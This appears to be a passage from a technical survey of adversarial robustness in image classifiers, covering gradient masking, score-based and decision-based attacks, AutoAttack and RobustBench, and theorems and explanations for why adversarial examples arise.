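The rippled surface shows most of these signs. The single downhill step fails at every budget, while about 8% of random points within 0.6 of the image are misclassified. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' results. Its accuracy was 67% on images altered to fool a different network, lower than the 80% under the designers' attack with full access to the defended network. A defence that shows none of the signs may still have a misleading gradient.

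They therefore asked for adaptive attacks, such as the three above, which a tester builds after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and no restriction beyond the stated budget and access. They also recommended running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail on it.

### Attacks that never use a slope

In principle, hiding the gradient does not affect an attacker who compares the surface's height at well-separated points, or who only checks which side of the decision boundary a point is on.

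*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses only the class scores. It first adds thin vertical stripes to the image, shifting each colour value up or down by the full ℓ∞ budget. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the shift in each colour channel to plus or minus the budget, and queries the network again. It keeps the change only if the margin has fallen. The squares shrink as the search continues, much as a gradient attack shortens its steps. On three ImageNet networks, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind.

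Many attacks that use scores lack this advantage because they estimate the gradient from differences between nearby points, and Andriushchenko and colleagues noted that masking can defeat these too. On the surface with the ripple, comparing the margins at s = 0.001 and s = −0.001 gives the same wrong direction as the gradient, while comparing those at 0.1 and −0.1 gives the right one. Extreme saturation can also hurt any search that depends on scores if the computer has rounded the returned probabilities to 1 and 0.

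An attack that uses only the network's final label avoids even that problem. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies. It tries small random changes, keeps those that leave the image misclassified, and gradually moves along the decision boundary toward the original image. On standard vision tasks, the final changes to the image were about as small as those made by gradient attacks.

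These searches need many more queries, and they are usually weaker where the gradient is reliable. They are most useful as a check on gradient attacks.

### AutoAttack

By 2020 the usual test was still PGD with settings that each paper chose for itself. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into one fixed test, AutoAttack, with nothing for the user to adjust:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the ordinary loss with a step size that adjusts itself. It starts with steps of twice the budget, enough to cross the whole box. At set checkpoints, it halves the steps if fewer than three quarters of the recent ones raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, and resumes from the best point so far. This removes the errors that come from a badly chosen step size.
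- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a version of the scale-free loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. It is there to deal with saturated outputs.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, where PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. It also tries nine target classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries, covers the cases in which all gradients mislead.

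An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 networks without random components, from recently published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. The largest fall, on MNIST, was from 64.25% to 0%. For the exception, the figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used an attack with 180 restarts, which took far more computation.

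The next table shows why one attack isn't enough. It covers four CIFAR-10 networks: the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, and three defences from 2019 and 2020 by the teams of Atzmon, Pang and Xiao. The Atzmon network is the one with the saturated outputs. All figures are accuracies in percent, at a budget of 8/255 or very close to it.

| Network | Unaltered images | Published robust accuracy | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
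|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the Mądry network, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same results and Square Attack is the weakest, which is the normal pattern. On the Pang network, the ordinary loss is almost useless to the attacker, although the network has no robustness. On the Xiao network, FAB does not succeed on any image, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, does best.

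Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, and later work has found gaps in it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate robustness, describes an attack by Guo and others that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. Guo's attack targets a form of masking in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and misdirects the search. The survey also cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some settings.

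### Which networks RobustBench accepts

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, turned the test into a public leaderboard. A fixed test is reliable only for networks that its attacks can handle, so they set three conditions for entry:

- The network must in general have nonzero gradients over its inputs. Step-like encodings fail this condition. Testing them takes either weaker attacks without gradients or a substitute gradient made for that one defence.
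- It must give the same output every time it receives the same input. Randomness adds noise to the gradients, and averaging over runs does not always remove enough of it.
- It must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Computing a gradient through such a loop is very hard or very expensive.

These conditions exclude some defences that might be sound. Croce and colleagues accepted this because they thought reliable figures mattered more than openness, and they offered to relax the conditions once good standard tests existed.

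They also built the second warning sign into AutoAttack. The program prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. They added this rule because of the Xiao network. When they ran Square Attack on it from 30 random starts instead of one, its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The original paper had reported 52.4%.

### A randomised defence in 2026

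*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 for a network trained without attacked images. Its units behave like coupled oscillators, each with a direction that its neighbours pull towards their own. Before learning any labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. The oscillators start in random positions, so the output varies from run to run. The robust accuracy is an average over five trained networks, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. Accuracy on unaltered images was 86.81%.

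Figures like this are not comparable with those of deterministic networks because the test is different. Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, which omits FAB and Square Attack, leaving only the two PGD searches, and averages each gradient over 20 runs.

Scores for randomised and deterministic networks also measure different quantities. Suppose a randomised network labels an altered image correctly on 60% of runs. An average over runs counts this as 0.6 of a success, while a majority vote counts it as a full success. An attacker who can submit the image ten times will fail to get a wrong label less than 1% of the time. Habibi and colleagues present the scores of deterministic networks only as context.

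Their own checks gave mixed results. Square Attack alone left 81.81% accuracy, more than the gradient attacks did, as expected if the gradients were informative. But images altered to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 left only 70.59%. A transferred attack that beats one with full access is the second of the five warning signs, and this result puts worst-case accuracy at least six points below the headline figure. They acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further. Two runs with identical printed settings in a table of training variations scored 75.85% and 30.13%, which raises another doubt.

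The best earlier result they cite under the same protocol, 71.29%, came from a defence that cleans each image with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise). Talluri reports that Kassis and others showed in 2025 that the robustness of this type of defence collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and draws enough random samples.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) separates two questions that a single accuracy figure combines. The first is whether an escape exists, meaning a change within the budget that reaches the decision boundary. The second is whether a given attack finds it, which depends on how closely the attack's direction matches the direction that leads to the boundary. In the theory, progress per unit of distance is proportional to the cosine of the angle between these directions. On the surface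 with the ripple, an escape exists at s = 0.6, but at the image the angle is 180 degrees and the progress is negative. Gradient masking is then a failure to find escapes that still exist. The 76.63% is how often two particular attacks failed to find an escape, and the transferred images prove that an escape existed in some of those cases.

An adaptive test could begin with a variant that Habibi and colleagues also trained, in which the oscillators start from fixed positions. This variant scored 76.81%, so randomness seems to contribute little to the result. Because its output is deterministic, a tester could run all four parts of AutoAttack on it, with many restarts of Square Attack.

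For the randomised network, a tester could start the gradient search from the transferred images that already come close to succeeding, and increase the number of runs per gradient until accuracy stops falling. The tester should also replace the oscillator updates with a smoother approximation when computing the gradient, and raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. An accuracy near 70% after these tests would be remarkable for a network trained without attacks, and judging by earlier defences of this kind, it will probably be lower.

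## Whether high dimension makes the weakness unavoidable, from 2018

So many defences failed in 2017 and 2018 that some researchers began to suspect that no defence could work. They argued that in a space with thousands of dimensions, any classifier that makes a few mistakes may misclassify some point close to almost every input. Several groups proved versions of this claim in 2018. But the theorems rely on assumptions about the data, and later measurements suggest that real images don't satisfy them.

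### Why half of a sphere is close to everything

The sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions is the set of all points at distance 1 from the origin. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each squared coordinate averages 1/n. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, use this fact to show that nearly all points on the sphere lie close to the equator, wherever one puts the poles.

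Now colour the southern half of the sphere, along with every point within 0.05 of it. On an ordinary globe, the coloured share rises from 50% to 52.5%. In 3,072 dimensions, it rises to at least 98.6%. The figure comes from a bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used for a strip of width ε:

uncoloured share ≤ √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

For comparison, two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart.

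By the isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, any coloured set that covers half the sphere, however scattered, comes within 0.05 of at least as many points as a hemisphere does. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

### Two spheres, one inside the other

A good classifier misclassifies far less than half of its inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) analyzed this case in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their data were random points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which sphere a point came from.

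Suppose it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are as far as possible from the other points, on average, when they all lie in one cap around a pole. But nearly all of the sphere is close to the equator, so even a cap holding 1% of it reaches down almost that far. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% it is 2.33.

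| Error rate | Largest average distance, 500 dimensions | Largest average distance, 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.067 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.086 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.233 | 0.094 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only a little more than doubles the distance. The limit holds for every possible classifier, so on this dataset the only way to move errors farther away is to make far fewer of them.

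Gilmer and colleagues then trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new random points, but an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found none. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum.

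For the very accurate network, the theorem would allow an average distance to the nearest error of about 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million, and more at a lower rate. The network's errors were therefore closer than its accuracy required, so the theorem can't be the whole explanation, even on the data it was designed for.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost perfect and still have errors everywhere. It squares its hidden units, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

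α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z values are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect exactly when every α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the 500 values lay outside that range, and again 20 million random points produced no errors. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so values that are too high and too low average out. An attacker can shift the point toward the few worst axes.

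With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary, and no adversarial examples remained. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another solution that needs only a modest amount of data and links points less than a set distance apart. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost exactly 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, so a set distance between those values links only the inner points into a group. High dimension makes small error rates dangerous on this dataset, but it doesn't force a classifier to make errors.

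### Theorems that cover every classifier

Shafahi and colleagues proved a result that applies even to a perfect classifier. Their inputs fill a cube, as images do when every pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Take a class c to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. The other labels then cover at least half, so widening their region by a short distance takes in nearly all of the cube. An image of class c can be safe only in the small remainder. How many of them fit there depends on how densely the class can pack its images, which the theorem expresses as U, the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. The share of the class that the classifier gets wrong, or that an attacker can push to another label within an ℓ2 distance of ε, is at least

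1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.)

If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough to get 99.3% of its images misclassified. The formula doesn't include the dimension n, but the cube's longest diagonal is √n, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the same change becomes smaller relative to the cube as images grow.

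The guarantee disappears for small changes when U is large. Suppose the class fills only 99% of the range of each of the 3,072 values. It then occupies almost none of the total volume, so U is at least 2.5 × 10¹³. At that value, the formula guarantees nothing for changes shorter than about 3, which is six times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

The theorem is also necessarily weak for ℓ∞ budgets. Suppose the images are evenly spread and the class depends only on whether the first value is above one half. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, which is tiny in this space, is enough to fool the classifier on every image, but an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change the answer on only 6.3% of them.

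This example also shows that in a theorem about perfect classifiers, an "adversarial" change alters the image's true class, because a classifier that is always right changes its label only when the true class changes. That is a poor model of a photograph of a pig that the network mislabels but people still recognize as a pig.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth function g produces every image from d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, roughly as image generators do. If g never stretches distances by more than a factor L, and no label covers more than half of the images, then a change of length 2L is enough to alter the label of at least 83% of them, whatever the classifier. The typical length of an image, on the same scale, is about √d. With L = 1, the change is 20% of the image's length when d is 100 and 2%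 when d is 10,000. The relevant dimension is d, the number of independent ways in which images vary, rather than the number of pixels.

They also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share adversarial changes on most images, which gives one possible reason for transfer.

For a generator trained on CIFAR-10 with d = 100, their theorem implies that a change no longer than 10% of an image's length can fool a classifier on a quarter of the images. In experiments, the corresponding change was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so the networks were 500 and 50 times more fragile than the theorem requires. The researchers thought, however, that their estimate of the generator's smoothness made the 10% limit too high.

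Bastounis and colleagues sort results of this kind by the classifiers and the data that they cover. The table has five of them.

| Result | Classifiers covered | Data assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Any that makes errors | Even spread over two spheres |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Any | No class too densely packed |
| Fawzi and colleagues, 2018 | Any | Smooth function of random numbers |
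| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | Networks treated as linear near the input | Any |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU networks with random weights | None, since there is no training |

Each of these theorems restricts either the data or the classifier. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) adds another result for networks with random weights. No theorem can hold for every classifier on every dataset. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest possible image resists all changes shorter than r.

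### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided assumptions about natural images by studying one image at a time, surrounded by random noise whose distribution they knew exactly. If the decision boundary is flat, the error rate in noise fixes the distance to the boundary:

distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

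Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value and μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance is 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, so a typical noisy copy is 24 times as far away as the nearest error.

This fits the finding by Sutton and colleagues that noise rarely reveals a nearby boundary. Even noise 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary crosses it only about 1% of the time.

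Ford and colleagues compared the formula with several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. One photograph of a panda shows both the agreement and its limits. In noise with σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle", from which the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246. A search for that label found an error at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

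They also gave a limit that holds for every classifier, whether or not its boundary is flat. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The networks came close to this limit. It doesn't cover the original photograph, which is a single point and could in principle be much farther from any error.

On this account, a network's error rate on noisy inputs roughly predicts the distance to the nearest error, and the open question is why that rate is so high. Training on noise does not remove these errors. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

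The connection also provides a check on new defences that takes little compute, since counting errors in noise requires no gradients. Adversarial training made networks more accurate in noise, but several published defences that hid their gradients did no better than an ordinary network. One adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, as it resisted small changes but did not improve in noise. Its boundary was far from flat, so the formula did not apply.

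### Whether real images meet the conditions

If natural images were as concentrated as points on a sphere, every set containing 5% of them would lie within a short distance of most of the others. One can test this by looking for a counterexample. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) describes the first general method for doing so. It searches for a set that contains a given share of the images and, when expanded by the attacker's budget, takes in as few others as possible. The best sets it found left a large gap between the theoretical limit on robustness and the robustness of the best networks of the time.

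Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found sets that gain far fewer images when widened, by cutting the space with a single plane. They chose directions along which images vary widely, so that a small shift of the plane passes few of them. On CIFAR-10, their set contained 5.2% of the test images. It contained 6.3% when widened by the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 18.1% for the set from 2019. At double the budget it contained 7.3%.

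Concentration alone would therefore allow a classifier with about 5% ordinary error to have a robust accuracy of more than 93%. The adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues scored 44% under AutoAttack. Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap on MNIST. A region with a flat boundary that held 1% of the digits was at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a random digit, while the nearest errors of an ordinary network with 0.7% error were at an average distance of 1.3.

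Prescott and colleagues construct a hypothetical robust classifier by changing the true labels inside the chosen set, and nobody knows whether a network could learn anything like it. Real errors also tend not to fall on one side of a single plane. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds a more realistic condition, that the errors fall on images whose labels people disagree about. This extra condition can only lower the estimated limit, so 93% is probably too optimistic for classifiers that anyone could train.

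The density condition in the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues fails by a much wider margin. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) works in the opposite direction from the inevitability theorems, showing that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in an exponentially small part of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether photographs meet this condition. For each class in three image collections, they fitted the tightest box they could along the directions in which the images vary, and wrote its volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. For pictures of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, λ averaged 0.80, which gives a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. At 96 by 96 pixels, the average λ rose to 2.91.

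With λ = 0.80, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the attacker is allowed to change every pixel value by about half the brightness range. The successful attacks in the same study typically changed values by 1% or less. The rise in λ is less certain than the fact that λ is large. At 96 pixels a side there are 27,648 inputs, and the researchers had only about 30,000 images per class, nearly all of them altered copies of a few hundred originals. With so few samples, a box looks thinner than it is in some directions. This problem is much smaller at 32 pixels, where the theorem already gives no useful guarantee.

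A tiny volume is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because the classes must also lie far enough apart. Nobody has a practical way to check that distance for natural images, so the theorems leave open whether a robust classifier for photographs exists.

The number of pixels also matters less than it seems. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical ones. They proved that when the digits are twice as wide, the best possible classifier withstands ℓ2 changes exactly twice as large, which is the same change per pixel. Networks with standard training still became easier to fool on the larger digits, so the training caused that trend. When they compared enlarged MNIST with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of inputs (3,136 and 3,072), the CIFAR-10 networks were far more fragile, with or without adversarial training. They attributed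 this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

People are the most familiar evidence that a robust classifier is possible. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their theorem covers any classifier, including human vision. If small changes don't fool people, then no smooth function of a very large number of random numbers can produce natural images, and the theorem's premise fails. They assume that people are robust, which is hard to test because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system and attack it the way researchers attack networks. But people still recognise the pig in the images that fool networks, so those particular errors are avoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory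 of deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### How large a smooth network has to be

Even if a robust classifier exists, a given network may be too small to represent it. Bastounis and colleagues describe a theorem showing that, on a specially built dataset, every accurate network with certain layer sizes is vulnerable, while a larger network is both accurate and stable.

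Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a general version. Fitting n training examples takes roughly n adjustable weights. They proved that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of inputs. As *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states the law, a model with p weights that fits its data must have a steepest slope L of at least about

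√(nd/p)

The proof assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the model fits them with an error below the noise level, so it has partly memorised them. It also assumes isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure in which any function with a gentle slope is almost constant over most of the data. In outline, a function with slope at most L has a probability of only about exp(−d/L²) of matching one noisy label, and about exp(−nd/L²) of matching n labels. A model with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

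For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, nd is about 154 million. Leaving out constants, a model with 50,000 weights that fits the data must have a slope of at least 55 somewhere, and the bound falls to 1 only at 154 million weights. Halving this minimum slope takes four times as many weights. This may be one reason why networks far larger than their training sets are useful.

The figure of 154 million depends on isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions, which is doubtful for photographs given the measurements above. For arbitrary data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* gives a bound of only √(n/p), without the factor d, so a number of weights proportional to n may be enough. Given the two results, the necessary size for CIFAR-10 could be between roughly 50,000 and 154 million weights. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later extensions, including one from squared error to the losses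 commonly used for classifiers.

The law sets a minimum size, but a network above it won't necessarily be smooth. A large network can represent a great many steep functions as well as a smooth one, and training has to find the smooth one. The law also concerns the steepest slope anywhere on the surface, so a network below the minimum could be steep only in places that no attacker can reach from a real image. Even a network above the minimum that fits every training image smoothly could still put the boundary too close to new images.

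## Why ordinary training to high accuracy leaves the weakness in place, 2016 to 2026

The loss on a training image depends on the network's output for that exact image, and test accuracy is the share of other natural images the network classifies correctly. Neither directly constrains the response surface a short distance from those images.

Take a classifier with two inputs, and suppose that all its examples lie on the line x2 = 0, one class at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). The classifier is linear with weights (1, 5), so it answers "first class" whenever x1 + 5x2 is positive. It gets every example right. Yet the distance from (1, 0) to the decision boundary is only

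1/√(1² + 5²) = 0.20

With weights (1, 0), the distance to the decision boundary would be 1. The attacker's shortest route ends at (0.96, −0.19) and runs almost perpendicular to the line that holds the data.

Test accuracy is 100% whatever the second weight is, so measuring it doesn't reveal a bad value. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss for each weight is proportional to the matching input. Because x2 is zero in every example, training leaves the second weight at its random starting value.

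More training helps indirectly by raising the first weight, which turns the boundary upright. But the loss flattens as the margin grows, so progress soon becomes very slow. With gradient steps of size 1, the first weight reaches 5 after about 150 steps, which puts the boundary at a distance of 0.71. It reaches 10 after about 22,000 steps (0.89) and 20 after about 485 million (0.97). Weight decay, a small penalty on large weights that most training recipes include, would remove the problem sooner, since shrinking the second weight doesn't raise the loss on any example.

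The toy case therefore explains why a highly accurate classifier can have a fragile boundary, but not why training on real images with weight decay still produces one. Researchers have proposed several reasons since 2016.

### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, first argued against the linear explanation by pointing out that the score of the image itself grows with the number of inputs as fast as the effect of a change aligned with the weights. They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Half of every image was random noise, and the other half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noisy half, so an attacker could change its answer only by lightening the black half past grey, where a person would change their answer too.

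One explanation is that natural images occupy a thin part of the input space. The decision boundary has to cut that part in the right place, but outside it the boundary can run in any direction, including at a shallow angle close to the data. This tilt can be measured against the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives an image the label of the class whose average image is closer. When the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors is 0°, the boundary lies midway between the class averages. Near 90°, it almost touches the data. In a toy example, the angle is 79°.

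Real images vary at least a little in most directions, so a tilt does change some answers. Suppose the data follow a bell curve, with variance v along the direction that the classifier mainly uses and a much smaller variance u along a nearly flat one. Tilting the boundary toward the flat direction, from angle θ₁ to θ₂, changes the labels of this share of the images:

(1/π) · [arctan(√(u/v) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(u/v) tan θ₁)]

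If the data's variance in the flat direction is a millionth of its variance in the other direction, tilting the classifier's boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. For an image with no component in the flat direction, the same tilt cuts the distance to the boundary to less than a sixth of what it was.

Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting, in which a classifier fits chance features of its training examples that don't recur in new ones. They replaced 5% of the half-and-half images with pure noise, so no classifier could get below 2.5% error on new images. A support vector machine that was allowed to misclassify some training examples ended up 3° from the nearest-centroid classifier. One that had to classify every training example correctly used a direction that happened to separate the noise images. It was tilted 87° from the nearest-centroid classifier, and barely visible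 changes fooled it.

The same thing happened with a classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. Across seven strengths of regularisation (the penalty that discourages a complicated fit), the angle ranged from 4° at the strongest to 83° at the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. At the weak settings, the weights relied on directions in which the digits vary little, but never on directions in which they don't vary at all, because those can't help to fit the data. The toy case is therefore only part of the explanation.

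One extreme classifier came from whitening, a standard preparation step that rescales every direction of variation to the same size. Rounding errors had left tiny variations in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified them enormously. The classifier made only 1.5% errors on test digits, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to reverse its answer. Random noise would fool this classifier too, so it is a poor model of deep networks, which withstand noise well. It does show that high test accuracy does not ensure that inputs lie far from the decision boundary.

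They suspected that adversarial examples for deep networks also come from overfitting and that suitable regularisation might remove them, though they admitted nobody knew how to regularise deep networks for this purpose.

### Leaving the data manifold

If the tilting picture is right, attacks on deep networks should move images away from the data manifold. Testing this requires knowing where the manifold is, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset with a known manifold. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them by known amounts, so a known set of numbers determined every valid image. They then attacked small convolutional networks trained on these letters and searched for the valid image closest to each adversarial example. Almost every time, it was the original image,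 which means the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the manifold.

They also ran an attack that could change only the underlying numbers, so its results were always valid letters of the right class. Such on-manifold errors exist, but they are harder to find than the usual ones and different in kind. As the number of training images increased from 250 to 40,000, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell, while the success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed. On photographs of faces, they also measured the average size of the change needed for an attack to succeed, which, unlike a success rate, has no upper limit, and reached the same conclusion.

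An on-manifold adversarial example is a test error that an attacker has looked for, and more data removes it. Additional valid images do not fix errors off the manifold, because they give no information about the surface there. This is strong evidence that accuracy and robustness can be separate, at least for small networks on simple images.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an explanation for how training brings the boundary so close to the images. A new network's boundary has a random orientation, and many images lie on its wrong side. Each training step moves the boundary toward those images, mostly in directions that lead off the manifold, as nearly all directions do. After a few passes through the data, the boundary lies close along the manifold. A longer second phase forms shallow dimples in the boundary,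 so that it passes just below the cats and just above the bowls of guacamole, the paper's two example classes. Because the slope at right angles to the manifold is steep, shallow dimples are enough for high confidence, but an attacker can also move an image across the boundary with a tiny change. Cats and guacamole can therefore be far apart on the manifold even though each lies just above or below the other's region.

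Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in a two-layer network trained on points from a line in two dimensions and from a plane in three. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary, which dropped quickly in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. This fits the clinging phase, but it also fits any other account in which training makes the network more sensitive.

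Their measurements on three standard datasets are more informative. They approximated the manifold near each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from the code. They then compared the length of each adversarial change with the length of its part along the manifold.

| Dataset | Inputs | Length of code | Full length ÷ length along manifold | Same ratio for a random direction | Extra distance for an attack confined to the manifold | Share of the effect due to the part along the manifold |
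|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 times | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 times | 4% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 times | 2% |

An attack confined to directions off the manifold needed a change only 1% to 3% longer than an unrestricted one.

The three measured columns are nearly the same measurement, because when the boundary is nearly flat they all depend on the angle between the network's gradient and the manifold. If the ratio of lengths is R, an attack confined to the manifold needs a change R times as long as an unrestricted attack does, and the part of the unrestricted change that lies along the manifold supplies 1/R² of its effect. For the three ratios, 1/R² is 7%, 3% and 3%.

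That angle is about what chance would give. A random direction is almost perpendicular to a manifold with so few dimensions, and on MNIST and ImageNet the adversarial changes were less perpendicular than a random one. The near-right angles in the letters experiment have the same explanation, since the six numbers for position and shape account for only about 9% of the length of a random change to 784 pixels. The networks seem to weight all directions about equally, rather than favoring those off the manifold, and few directions lie along it. This is still a flaw, because a classifier with weights (1, 0) in the toy case would have a ratio of 1.

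The approximation of the manifold is also crude. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 images were an average distance of 7.88 from the originals, while the attack could move an image by at most 0.5. Some of what the table lists as off the manifold must be ordinary detail that the autoencoder lost.

The dimpled manifold explanation has two other difficulties. Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples that stayed on their inner sphere, so such examples don't have to lie off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues themselves listed transfer between networks as the main problem they couldn't explain. The decision boundaries of two networks could both follow the manifold closely and still have dimples of different shapes.

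### Fragile features that really predict

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many of the sensitive directions are useful for classifying natural images, whereas in the accounts above they are useless.

In a slightly changed version of the toy data, the class averages are (1, 0.02) and (−1, −0.02), and the standard deviation within each class is 1 for x1 but only 0.01 for x2. A classifier that uses x1 alone is right 84% of the time. The best possible classifier has weights (1, 200) and is right 98.7% of the time. A large second weight is now the correct result of training, but the boundary is only 0.025 from each class average, and an attacker who can shift x2 by 0.04 can reduce accuracy to 9%.

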